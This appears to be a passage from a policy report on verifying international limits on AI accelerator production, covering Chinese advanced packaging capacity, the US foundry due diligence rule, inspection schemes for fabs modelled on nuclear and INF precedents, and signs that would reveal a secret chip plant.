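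Chinese firms are also adding capacity quickly. TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026) counted nearly ten major projects announced between May and July 2026, together worth close to 40 billion yuan (about $6 billion), including a JCET project worth 7.8 billion yuan. Some of that money is for car chips and memory, but an agreement signed in 2027 would probably have to cover more capable lines, at more companies, than one signed in 2025.

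China's need for foreign equipment won't limit its number of packaging lines much. Asia Times argues that assembly and packaging are relatively immune to American technology controls because China already has a large packaging industry with sophisticated technology. That claim covers the whole sector, but details about specific machines support it. Patel and colleagues say that the best foreign bonding machines for stacking HBM, such as those from South Korea's Hanmi, are restricted, but that older machines can do the job more slowly without adding much cost. Japanese suppliers could still sell China leading tools for making through-silicon vias. Patel and colleagues are writing about memory, but joining stacks to an interposer takes similar machines.

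Few packaging lines handle today's Ascends, but that reflects the market and could change within a couple of years. Fedasiuk and Torres count packaging as one of three bottlenecks in Chinese accelerator production and say that fabricating the logic is the hardest of the three to replicate.

### What leaves the line

A packaged accelerator is a much better unit to count than a wafer or a loose die. It contains a fixed number of dies and memory stacks, and final testing measures its actual speed, so its register entry doesn't require a yield estimate.

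Packaging can be split between companies, however. TSMC has at times done the chip-on-wafer step itself and sent the assemblies to outside firms, which mounted them on substrates and tested them. If a Chinese plant did the same, it would ship untested assemblies that aren't yet registered as accelerators. Inspectors would need to number the assemblies at the first plant and match them to finished packages at the second.

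JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack CXMT's memory, and both already package logic chips. If a firm stacked HBM and joined it to Ascend dies at one site, no outside supplier or customer would have records of the handover. An agreement could require the site to keep separate accounts for the two jobs, as nuclear plants do for areas that handle different material.

The strongest check at a packaging line is to compare the quantities of several independently supplied parts. Suppose the hypothetical fab sends its 160,000 declared good dies each month to one plant. That plant should start 80,000 two-die packages and use 640,000 memory stacks, 80,000 interposers and 80,000 substrates. Substrates are especially useful to count because each is made for one design, while a blank wafer could be used for many different chips. If the plant bought 110,000 Ascend substrates in a month, it would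 have to explain the extra 30,000.

### Packaging yield

Packaging loses less than a fab, but the loss is still big enough to hide a large cluster. At the 910C's reported 75% yield, the plant in the example would produce 60,000 working accelerators and 20,000 failures each month. Understating the yield by one point would hide 800 accelerators a month, or 9,600 a year. Understating it by three points would hide more accelerators in a year than the 25,000 that reportedly trained GPT-4. Packaging yield is still safer to rely on than die yield, because understating die yield by one point on the same chain would hide two or three times as many accelerators, or 24,000 a year before packaging losses.

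Testing the parts before assembly doesn't remove the yield loss, because most of it happens afterwards. If each of a package's n parts has the same chance p of being joined properly, the yield is pⁿ, as with the layers of a memory stack. A 910C has ten main parts, so a 75% yield means that each is joined properly about 97% of the time. At the same rate per part, a 950DT with two dies and four stacks would yield 84%, and a future design with 16 parts would yield 63%.

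A plant that reported a 75% yield for the 910C and still reported 75% after switching to the simpler 950DT would be implying that its packaging process had got worse. The yield model is too simple to prove the figure false, since large packages also fail by warping and some fail because they contain bad dies that passed the earlier test. But the unchanged figure would give inspectors a reason to ask for the plant's failure analysis.

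Failed packages are also easier to track than dead dies, because there would be 20,000 a month instead of 240,000, and each is a large object containing two numbered dies and eight serial-numbered memory stacks. Inspectors could plausibly store them all and re-test a sample. The plant would have a reason to object, because engineers will want to salvage the parts and, as Epoch AI points out, each failed package wastes more money as packages grow. Many failures are partial. An accelerator with one bad memory stack can still compute, so the register would have to include it at its reduced memory size.

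### Hiding or converting a packaging line

Everything so far assumes the parts reach a declared line. A state could instead divert dies and memory to an undeclared line, and even a perfect count at the declared plants would not reveal it.

A packaging line is much easier to hide than a fab. It needs no immersion scanners, and IAPS describes packaging as less complex than fabrication. The line in the running example would also be small. It would join 60,000 dies and 240,000 stacks a month, which takes 300,000 placements. Five machines running around the clock could do that, even at a slow 100 placements an hour each. If each of the 30,000 packages spent an hour in final test, the line would need about 42 test sockets. Grinding, moulding and sawing would take up more floor space, but the whole line would still be closer in size to a workshop than to a chip plant.

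Converting an existing site would be easier still. China's many packaging plants for phone, car and consumer chips already have saws, bonders, ovens, moulding presses and testers. A converted line would also need finer bonding machines, equipment for handling very thin wafers and a source of interposers. An old fab could make 2,000 interposer wafers a month and record them as another simple product. A line using organic interposers wouldn't need that fab.

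Japan's Disco makes most of the world's wafer saws and grinders, and Advantest and the American firm Teradyne make most of the testers for complex chips, so these firms' sales records would help a little in finding undeclared production. But the same machines are also used to make thousands of ordinary products, so they are much weaker evidence than an ASML scanner.

The state's main problem would be inexperience. A new line might start at a 50% yield. If it made 30,000 packages a month, it would lose half of them, along with 120,000 memory stacks, while Chinese HBM is scarce. A state would do better to take a crew from an experienced firm or run undeclared shifts at a declared plant, though cameras and seals could make undeclared shifts risky.

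Packaging is therefore the best place to count declared accelerators, but it is a poor barrier on its own. Unless dies and memory are also tightly accounted for, a state can send some of them to a hidden packaging line, and the count will cover only what it sends to the declared one. Tight accounts would leave the hidden line with nothing to package.

### The US foundry due diligence rule

The United States already requires packaging firms to vouch for what a chip is. It imposed this requirement through export controls, without an international agreement, after Huawei got its Ascend dies from TSMC through Sophgo.

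A foundry that doesn't do the packaging can't always tell what it is making. A customer could order a modest-looking die with 28 billion transistors, then have another firm put two of them in one package, for a total of 56 billion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, gives this kind of trick as a reason for its rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS settled on two things that companies can check. The foundry knows which process node it used, and it can establish the transistor count by talking to the packager.

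Under the rule, a foundry or outside packaging firm has to presume that a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted AI chip, which needs a US licence to go anywhere in the world. The original rule gave three ways to overcome the presumption:

1. A chip designer that BIS has approved, or that meets its criteria for an "authorized" designer, attests that the chip's performance is below the control limits.
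2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and attests to the transistor count of the finished package. According to ArentFox Schiff, a US law firm, the total has to be below 30 billion, or below a higher limit that starts at 35 billion if the package has no HBM.
3. A packaging firm on BIS's approved list gives the attestation.

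The transistor limit would also be a useful test for a register. Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's newest 7 nm-class process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, the two dies of an Ascend 950 would hold up to 90 billion transistors, while a phone processor the size of the Kirin 9020 would hold about 15 billion. Real designs are less dense than the process allows, but the difference is large enough to tell the two apart without inspecting their designs.

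CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* reported that no Chinese packaging firm had approved status under this system, and that TSMC had reportedly stopped shipping orders for packaging at sites in China, even sites owned by approved firms. Chinese designers could still use approved packagers outside China. On its face, the rule would have stopped the Sophgo orders, because nobody could attest for dies that a Chinese customer had packaged in China.

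The rule's legal standing was then unclear for over a year. Its worldwide licence requirement had first appeared in a companion measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. In an August 2026 letter, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) warned that foundries could read this as permission to ignore the packaging checks as well, though he believed TSMC and others had followed them. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026.

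An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed the route through a foreign packager. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, set a separate worldwide licence requirement for foundries and packagers handling chips from designers without approved or authorized status, and left fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), citing the rule's preamble, notes that designers based in or owned from China can now overcome the presumption only if they have approved or authorized status, which CSIS had said Chinese designers can't get. 이's Korean newspaper report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026), describes the change as a sharp cut to the fast track for approved packagers, meant to stop Chinese firms from using paper companies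 in third countries.

By the end of 2026 the US government was relying less on packagers' assurances and more on designers it had vetted. The change has been disruptive. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had held back several shipments while it checked them, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. TSMC had not confirmed the report. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

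On paper, the rule applies inside China too, but the US would struggle to enforce it there. The rule covers transfers within a country as well as exports, and the US claims authority over many foreign chips made with American technology, which SMIC uses. SMIC might therefore need a US licence to send Ascend dies to a packaging plant in China. The rule works on TSMC and Amkor because they would lose customers or equipment, or pay large fines, if they lied. SMIC and Huawei have been under US sanctions for years and make Ascends anyway, and BIS can't send inspectors to a packaging plant in Jiangsu.

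An international agreement would face a harder version of this problem, because the firm giving the attestation and the government checking it could both want the same false answer. The rule also requires attestation only of the kind of chip in a package. No one has to report how many packages left the line, so even truthful attestations from every Chinese packager would not give inspectors a count.

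## Inspection and monitoring inside declared plants

Counting accelerators without relying on the packager's own figures would require inspectors inside the plants, which researchers have proposed several times since 2023. Some of the methods have been used under older treaties, which put foreign inspectors in uranium plants and at the gate of a missile factory.

### What researchers have proposed

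The idea of inspecting fabs comes from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) described hypothetical inspection measures for cutting-edge fabs, as an illustration rather than a policy. The plant would report its AI chips and chipmaking machines. Inspectors would look for undeclared machines and signs of diversion, check that the building matched its declared design, and monitor the gates continuously, with instruments on the production line. According to the paper, inspecting the chipmaking machines directly might be much harder and more disruptive, and might expose more secrets. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also proposed inspecting fabs to establish how many chips they make and of what kind.

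Article VI of MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would have a technical body monitor logic and memory fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly, and track each new accelerator until it is installed in a declared data centre. A council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would have to approve sales of chipmaking equipment by consensus, even between members, because a state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. It could also cap annual production of AI chips so that no one could stockpile enough to break out of the agreement quickly. The draft leaves the monitoring methods and the definition of an AI chip plant to annexes that have yet to be written.

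Under the draft, a plant that inspectors can't track must stop making AI chips until the technical body accepts the tracking. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) includes the same rule. If monitoring failed everywhere, Scher and colleagues would consider banning all new AI chips. They point out that this would give up the chips' peaceful uses, and that inspectors would still have to check that fabs were making other products or had closed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down. Neither would work on SMIC's 7 nm line, which would keep running to make phone processors. A ban would still make inspection there simpler, because a single accelerator die made after the ban would prove a violation, whatever the plant's yield.

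Scher and Thiergart rate inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible in less than a year. This would involve inspectors, cameras, staff interviews, stock audits and a chain of custody, in which each firm documents every transfer and storage of components. They rate tracking raw materials and parts as medium in feasibility, taking one to three years. Both ratings are the two researchers' judgements, made on the assumption of strong political will. Getting inspectors into fabs within a year seems realistic, but designing a wafer test that SMIC couldn't rig would probably take longer. MIRI's *Summary* of their report, published in March 2026, says that the chip supply chain is easier to secure than data centres. Scher and colleagues call monitoring production "quite feasible", with China's own chipmakers as a caveat.

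Two long reports from 2025 focus on how states use chips, but parts of them also apply to factories. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They identify a trade-off between transparency and security, because a state that reveals enough to prove its compliance fears that it has made itself less safe. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three of them rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence) and need little preparation. How well these three work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are. They would suit a fab, since reporting a false yield would take the help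 of test engineers, people who handle scrap and whoever runs the software.

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, recommends but does not predict a joint US–Chinese regime called Plan A. Factories that make AI chips would register with the government and submit to inspections, as would the chips' buyers and the data centres that host them. Astral Codex Ten compares this to US regulation of factories that make Xanax, and adds that chip factories are fewer and belong to bigger companies. The comparison is fair for the paperwork, but a drug regulator wants to catch a cheating factory, whereas here the regulating government might itself be cheating, so the inspectors would have to include foreigners.

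### The factory gate at Votkinsk

A fab could ship accelerators as phone processors, much as the Soviet Union could have kept making banned SS-20 missiles and called them SS-25s. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles that included the SS-20 but allowed the longer-range SS-25. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk made both, and their first stages looked much alike from outside.

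The treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant and watch its gate around the clock. A Soviet team did the same at a missile plant in Magna, Utah. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, and in some cases X-ray it, but they couldn't enter the site. They could also have the plant open a few missile canisters a year. In early 1990, a few missiles left without a scan before the two sides settled a dispute over the X-ray machine.

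The monitoring lasted thirteen years, and no public record shows a banned missile leaving through the gate. But monitoring a plant's gate can only detect what leaves that plant. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which came from a different manufacturer, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

The method worked because a missile stage is bigger than a car. The 60,000 dies diverted each month in the running example would weigh 72 kg but take up only about 31 litres, less than many carry-on suitcases hold. A gate inspector would catch wafer carriers, machines and probably trays of finished packages, but employees could carry loose dies out in their pockets.

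### Uranium enrichment plants

An enrichment plant feeds uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Its operator can cheat in the same ways as a fab's operator, by diverting declared product or by bringing in undeclared material and processing it. The undeclared uranium doesn't show up in the plant's material balance, just as an unrecorded wafer doesn't show up in a fab's.

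Centrifuge designs are also secret, so in the early 1980s the countries that had them worked out a compromise with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Outside the centrifuge halls, inspectors weigh the steel cylinders that carry uranium in and out, and sample their contents. Inside, they make a limited number of unannounced visits, at about two hours' notice, following an agreed route and mostly just looking. Since the 1990s they have also wiped surfaces for dust, because single particles reveal how far a plant has enriched its uranium. These visits add to the routine nuclear safeguards, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* describes as declared accounts, on-site measurement, checks of the plant's layout, and surveillance.

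The best-known recent result came in January 2023, when IAEA inspectors on an unannounced visit to Iran's Fordow plant found that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges in a way that differed substantially from its declaration. Samples taken the next day contained particles enriched to nearly 84%, while Iran had declared 60%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations, and the IAEA later judged that explanation consistent with its evidence. The inspectors had caught an undeclared change to the piping that accounting for the plant's uranium might have missed. Earlier inspections of declared sites had not revealed Fordow itself, which Iran built in secret.

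Nuclear inspectors can find evidence of undeclared enrichment in dust collected at a plant. A lithography machine carries no comparable residue from the accelerator wafers it has exposed, so chip inspectors would depend much more on records and on finding the wafers themselves.

### Building a scheme for a fab

A scheme for a fab like SMIC's can combine these proposals and precedents, although nobody has tried it at a chip plant. Suppose the plant declares 60,000 advanced wafers a month and the state wants to add the hypothetical 5,000-wafer line without reporting it.

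The state first declares every building that can run the process, each major machine by serial number, the mask sets, and all stocks of blank wafers, dies and memory. Inspectors can check the scanners against ASML's sales records. A scanner missing from its declared location is worth tracing because it may be running elsewhere. The state would also have to report any later move of a machine, since Chinese fabs have already moved American machines between one another.

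Inspectors then walk the site with its drawings and look for every way a wafer could leave, including loading docks, waste chutes, tunnels and overhead tracks. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA publishes guidance on designing nuclear plants for easy inspection. China is still building fabs and packaging lines, so similar guidance would be cheapest to follow now.

### Where the plant ends

Inspectors have to define the plant's boundary before they count anything. This is hard when fabs are connected, like the two SMIC fabs that SemiAnalysis described as linked by an overhead track, or wafer bridge. If an agreement treated those fabs as separate, as US export controls do, inspectors might watch one building while wafers finished processing in the other.

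Hidden production would be hard to spot by watching carriers cross the bridge. A plant that processes 60,000 wafers a month, at 25 to a carrier, fills 2,400 carriers. If each carrier makes 500 trips between machines, the tracks handle about 40,000 moves a day. Hidden production of 5,000 wafers a month would add only about seven carriers a day to the bridge, if each crossed once.

Inspectors could install a reader on the bridge between the two buildings to record each wafer carrier that crosses. But wafers may legitimately cross many times, and the reader wouldn't record what the machines on the far side did to them. Cutting the track would make it simple to account for the wafers in each building, but it would reduce SMIC's output. The best rule is to treat everything a wafer can reach without passing an inspected gate as one plant. That plant would include both buildings and any packaging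 line later connected to the track.

The same rule helps with transport to other sites. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before any accelerator moves and let inspectors watch. A packaging plant producing 60,000 accelerators a month would have to plan its shipments two weeks ahead or let about 28,000 finished units pile up. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that theft in transit gets easier as violators need fewer chips.

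### Watching the line

Cameras and seals are the cheapest way to watch places where nothing should move. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide. In a fab, they belong on the die store, the scrap store, idle machines, and the docks. If a die bank is sealed, inspectors can check that the seals are intact instead of recounting the dies every month. Few cameras would need to point at the lithography bays, where the trade secrets are.

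Inspectors can learn the most from the plant's manufacturing execution system, the software that records which machine processed each wafer, when, and with which recipe. Each day the plant could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of every wafer carrier's record, a short code calculated from the record that would no longer match if anyone edited it. Inspectors would later request the full records of randomly chosen carriers and check them against the codes. The plant would disclose only a few records in full, but it would risk detection if it altered any record after submitting the codes.

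A plant could leave its hidden wafers out of the system altogether, but the wafers would still be in the building, where inspectors could stop carriers at random and ask for their records. The hypothetical line's 13,000 wafers in progress would fill 520 carriers. If 200 of every 2,600 carriers have no records, checking 38 gives a 95% chance of finding one. Having the same chance of detecting a tenth as much hidden production, 500 wafers a month, would take about 360 checks, which is still a few days' work. Inspectors would need access to every storage rack and would have to arrive with almost no notice. With a day's warning, a plant could move 520 carriers elsewhere.

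A fab can also record a wafer under a false product name. Inspectors could notice this without seeing the wafer's circuits. A picture of a finished wafer blurred to a resolution of about a millimetre would show roughly 80 large rectangles for the Ascend 910B and about 459 small ones for a phone processor. Huawei could get around this check by designing an accelerator from phone-sized dies. Matching the logic area of two 910B dies would take about ten of them, so with eight memory stacks the package would have 18 main parts instead of ten. In the simple packaging model used earlier, its yield would fall from 75% to about 60%, and the extra traffic between dies would slow the logic. A state might accept the lower yield and speed.

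Scher and colleagues would treat a broken or surplus accelerator as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. If the same rule applied to the dies numbered at wafer test, and some scrap were re-tested before destruction, the plant in the running example would have to explain 60,000 missing dies a month.

Finally, inspectors compare the dies and memory stacks recorded in finished packages with what the fab and memory makers sent, and check the performance measured at final test. The United States already has a rule somewhat like that last check. According to Astral Codex Ten, since January 2026 makers of certain AI chips sold to China have had to send them to an independent laboratory to confirm that the chips are no faster than reported.

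The steps differ a lot in which route around the register they can catch:

| Step | Diversion | False product entry | Old stock | Hidden plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of plant, machines and stocks | Sets the starting figures | Lists the masks for each product | Catches it only if someone finds the store | Missing machines are a clue |
| Layout check | Finds unwatched exits | No | Finds stores on the site | Finds linked buildings |
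| Gates and transport | Wafers and packages, rarely loose dies | No | Arrivals at the plant | No |
| Cameras and seals | Yes, at stores and docks | No | Only after declaration | No |
| Copied software logs | Wafers off the books | Yes, if the recipe or mask doesn't fit | No | No |
| Die numbers and wafer pictures | Good dies sent out as scrap | Yes, unless the dies are phone-sized | Unnumbered dies at a declared line | No |
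| Reconciliation at packaging | Missing dies and memory | Parts that don't fit the product | Yes, if the plant uses it | Missing parts are a clue |

Inspection and monitoring inside declared plants are most effective against diversion and fairly effective against false product entries. They miss old stock if the state keeps it away from declared plants. They do little against a hidden plant except deny it a supply of dies and memory.

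### Trade secrets

SMIC's recipes for making 7 nm chips without EUV are very valuable, as are its customers' chip designs, and inspectors who saw them could take that knowledge home. Most of the checks above need only carrier codes, time stamps, die counts and blurred pictures, which reveal little about either. Scher and Thiergart suggest that if someone has to examine a chip design, a small group of experts from each country could do it under strict information security.

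The history of uranium enrichment is somewhat encouraging about the risk of inspectors stealing trade secrets. The most famous theft of centrifuge designs was by A. Q. Khan, an employee of a Dutch subcontractor, who took them to Pakistan in the 1970s. Fabs already face the same risk from their own staff. But a fab's process is spread over hundreds of steps, and an inspector who sees only the timings could still learn how long each step takes and which steps cause problems.

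SMIC might worry more about disclosing a complete machine list, which would reveal the restricted American tools it has and could expose the firms that supplied them. The House Select Committee on the CCP has complained that gaps in servicing and verification let Chinese fabs maintain restricted machines. SMIC would have good reason to refuse a declaration that could be used as evidence for sanctions. An agreement might therefore need to bar the use of inspection data in export-control cases, which Washington would find hard to accept.

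Reciprocal inspections would make the risk to trade secrets worse for the American side, because Chinese inspectors would want the same access to plants in the United States and allied countries, whose processes are years ahead of SMIC's. That risk would be smaller if the agreement limited inspectors on both sides to counts and codes.

### Records the state controls

A government that wanted to cheat could order SMIC to run two sets of software, one for inspectors and one for the line. Fingerprints don't prevent this, because they only show that a file hasn't changed since the plant submitted it. Inspectors can guard against it by comparing the records with evidence that is harder to fake, such as the carriers on the track, the exposure counts in the scanners, the parts bought from outside and what individual workers say. Keeping two versions consistent across all of these would take many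 people. Whistleblowers in China would face serious risks, though, and Baker and colleagues treat protecting them from state suppression as a problem in its own right.

The equipment servicing that the House committee objects to also puts foreign engineers inside Chinese fabs. If the US government makes them leave, it will lose one of the few foreign sources of information there.

The host can also switch the monitoring off. From February 2021 Iran withheld the recordings from some IAEA cameras, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. The agency said afterwards that it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, and later inspections couldn't fully rebuild the record. The case closely resembles monitoring chip production, because the cameras were there to count machines as they left the workshop.

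Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Article VI's halt on untracked production has a similar effect on paper, but a state that removes cameras is unlikely to stop its line when asked. The rule is valuable mainly because other governments would learn of the breach within days and wouldn't have to argue about what the missing footage showed.

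### Military chips on the same line

A country with one advanced fab will probably want it to make chips for its armed forces, and won't let foreigners examine them. Scher and colleagues allow lighter checks at sensitive data centres, with more automation and less physical access. A fab could similarly seal military wafers in marked carriers that inspectors count but don't open.

The size of any such exemption matters. If 1% of 60,000 wafers a month were exempt and the state used them all for 910B dies at a 40% yield, it would get about 19,000 good dies a month, enough for some 115,000 accelerators a year before packaging losses. Genuine military needs are probably much smaller. Making 100,000 chips of 100 mm² a year at a 70% yield would take about 220 wafers. An exemption of 20 wafers a month would cover that, and would produce fewer than 4,000 accelerators a year if the state used it for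 accelerator dies instead.

Blurred pictures would work here too, since a missile's guidance chip is unlikely to be as large as a postage stamp. The other option is to move military work to a separate line. The START I treaty made monitoring easier by keeping missiles away from space-launch sites, and Scher and colleagues would keep AI chips apart from other computers in data centres for the same reason. For SMIC, a separate 7 nm line would reserve scarce machines for a few hundred wafers a year.

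### Cost

Inspectors themselves would be cheap by the standards of this industry. If ten plants each had 30 inspectors, as Votkinsk did, and each inspector cost $500,000 a year with travel and equipment, the total would be $150 million a year, or a little over 1% of SMIC's annual revenue at its current rate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assigns only two resident inspectors to each commercial power plant, but the operators of those plants aren't trying to deceive it on their government's behalf.

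Astral Codex Ten guesses that all of Plan A's rules together would raise chip prices by a few percent. Since the price of computing power falls by about 30% a year, a 3% rise would cancel about one month's progress. It also guesses that the rules would move the AI chip industry from around the 50th percentile of regulatory burden among US industries to around the 95th. A chip expert consulted for the post put the shift at 20th to 95th, which suggests that nobody really knows. Neither estimate covers the production delays that inspections might cause, which would probably worry a fab manager more than fees.

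### Why a government would agree

Moscow resisted on-site inspection for most of the Cold War, then accepted it at its Votkinsk missile plant within a few years of a change in leadership. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with widening the options for arms control in that period. Better inspection methods might also widen the options for controlling chips, but governments would still need the political will to accept inspections.

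The MIRI draft tries to give countries an incentive to join. Members could keep making and buying AI chips under monitoring, while there would be a presumption against selling chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders. This threat is strong for most countries but weaker for China, which is already under American controls on both. Beijing would probably ask for relief from those controls before opening SMIC to inspectors, since doing so would give up the secrecy that protects its suppliers. Even Plan A doesn't expect its proposal to become politically thinkable until 2028 or 2029, according to Astral Codex Ten, and in its scenario that takes a visible crisis in AI.

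TSMC would pose its own difficulty for Washington. Most of the world's best accelerator dies come from Taiwan, so Beijing, which claims the island as its territory, would insist on inspecting there. Taipei might admit inspectors who answered to an international body, but would be unlikely to admit any who answered to Beijing. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to be able to verify compliance independently, so TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, the most advanced in the world, might need a different inspection arrangement from SMIC's.

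## Secret chip plants and what would reveal them

Inspectors could monitor every declared fab perfectly and still miss one that the state had not declared. The nuclear record suggests that states that cheat prefer to use secret facilities. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards, the standard inspection agreement since the 1970s. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities, and ordinary inspections missed all of them. Effective inspections at SMIC would likewise give a state that wanted unregistered accelerators a reason to make them elsewhere.

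### What a hidden plant would need

Suppose the hypothetical line of 5,000 wafers a month stood alone in an undeclared plant. No Chinese fab has published what such a line consumes, so the amounts below are mostly scaled down from TSMC's plants and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. For example, TSMC used about 25 TWh of electricity in 2023 and shipped about 12 million wafers, or roughly 2,000 kWh per wafer. A 7 nm process without EUV probably needs more than that average, so the range in the table goes up to double. The scanner count is about twice the earlier figure of two and a half machines running nonstop, on the assumption that real ones achieve about half that rate.

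| Need | Rough amount | Trace | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | 5 | Sales, shipping and service records | ASML, Dutch customs |
| Etching, deposition and inspection tools | 100–200 machines | Sales records, orders for spare parts | American, Japanese and Chinese toolmakers |
| Clean room | About 10,000 m² | Construction, large air-handling plant | Satellites, neighbours |
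| Electricity | 14–28 MW | Substation, cooling towers | Satellites, the state grid |
| Water | 1,300–2,700 m³ a day | Purification plant, waste water | Local utility, satellites |
| Gases | Bulk nitrogen, plus small amounts of toxic gases | Tanks, special deliveries | Gas suppliers, satellites |
| Photoresist (the light-sensitive coating) | About 12,000 litres a year | Steady imports | Mostly Japanese suppliers |
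| Masks | 80 or more per design | Almost none if SMIC makes them | SMIC's mask shop |
| Experienced staff | 500–1,000 | Job adverts, engineers who change employer | Recruiters, colleagues, journalists |

The cost of equipping a secret fab would be hard to notice in China's total spending on chipmaking equipment. The prices that Fedasiuk and Torres give for China's 2024 purchases imply $55–80 million per immersion scanner. Lithography usually takes a fifth to a quarter of a fab's equipment budget, so a fab with five scanners would need about $1–2 billion of equipment. China spent a record $49.5 billion on fab equipment in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

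The plant's power and water use would also be modest. A plant drawing 28 MW uses about as much power as a medium-sized data centre and about as much water as a small town. Local officials would certainly notice, but they answer to the state that is hiding the plant.

Photoresist is a more interesting trace because it spoils. Most kinds keep for less than a year or so, so a hidden fab couldn't stockpile a decade's supply before an agreement began. Chinese firms make under 1% of the photoresist their country uses for deep-ultraviolet lithography, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, so the fab would depend on regular foreign deliveries for as long as it ran. But it would need only 12,000 litres, or about 3,000 of the one-gallon bottles that suppliers ship. If SMIC declared 60,000 advanced wafers a month, it would need twelve times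 as much. A state could order 8% extra for SMIC and divert it to the hidden fab, and inspectors would catch this only by comparing SMIC's purchases with its exposure counts.

A new secret plant would also probably need three to five years from groundbreaking to a useful yield, unless the state moved SMIC's own engineers there, which would leave SMIC's declared lines short of people. TSMC broke ground on its first 5 nm fab in January 2018 and reached volume production a little over two years later. Its first fab in Arizona took nearly four years. Engineers then have to raise the yield. SMIC, which has the most experienced 7 nm engineers in China, was reportedly still getting about 20% on Ascend dies some two years after it began volume production.

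### Finding the building and learning its purpose

Satellites are good at finding large new buildings, but they can't cover everywhere at once. Defense One (2021) relayed an informal estimate that it would take 8 million analysts to check images of the whole Earth by eye every day. Software that flags new construction can greatly reduce that number, but someone still has to decide which of China's many new factories to examine more closely. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) describe how nuclear inspectors use imagery to plan visits, check that a state's declaration is complete, and investigate allegations from other sources.

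Outside tips often matter more than satellite images. NTI's *Commercial satellite imagery* describes a case in Myanmar, where villagers said the government had taken their farms and built a giant factory. Some suspected it was a secret centrifuge plant. Researchers used the villagers' account to find the site and buy images of it. The factory looked exactly like others in the country's defence industry. The images also made a buried centrifuge hall unlikely, because builders normally make large underground halls by digging an enormous pit and covering it over, and a pit that size is hard to miss from above.

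OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* summarises a Financial Times investigation of three chip plants built in the same distinctive style in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. The newspaper had satellite images and visited the area, but it relied on several people who knew about the project to identify Huawei as the key player. A later Financial Times report, relayed in The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*, described three plants dedicated to making AI chips for Huawei, the first due to start by the end of 2025. It said their combined output might exceed that of SMIC's comparable lines at the time. Their ownership was unclear, and Huawei said it had no plans for plants of its own.

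So outsiders knew about the buildings but still disagreed about whose they were. A 7 nm fab looks much like a 28 nm fab from above, with the same air handling, gas tanks and substation. Missile silos are far easier to recognise, and Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* recounts how commercial images exposed fields of them that China had not disclosed. Even so, analysts speculated that Beijing may have wanted the silos seen.

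The people who work on a secret plant can also reveal it. The best recent test is China's prototype EUV machine, which shows that a chip project can stay secret for some years. Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025) revealed in December that a team including former ASML engineers had finished the machine early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, where it filled nearly a whole factory floor. Some engineers worked under false names, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, and Tom's Hardware reports that more than 3,000 researchers work across the programme. That is several times the staff of the hypothetical plant, yet the public learned of the prototype only months after its completion. Foreign intelligence agencies may well have known sooner.

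Recruitment leaves records even when a company discloses nothing. Aishengna, a state-owned Shanghai firm founded in August 2023, has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations. In July 2026, Potkin (2026) reported for Reuters, citing an unnamed source, that it made China's first domestic immersion scanners. Corporate and recruitment records then showed that it shared an address with Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up with links to Huawei. A state hiding a plant from inspectors would presumably advertise fewer jobs, but it would still have to hire or transfer several hundred people with rare skills, and their former colleagues would notice them leaving.

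### Scanner servicing as evidence

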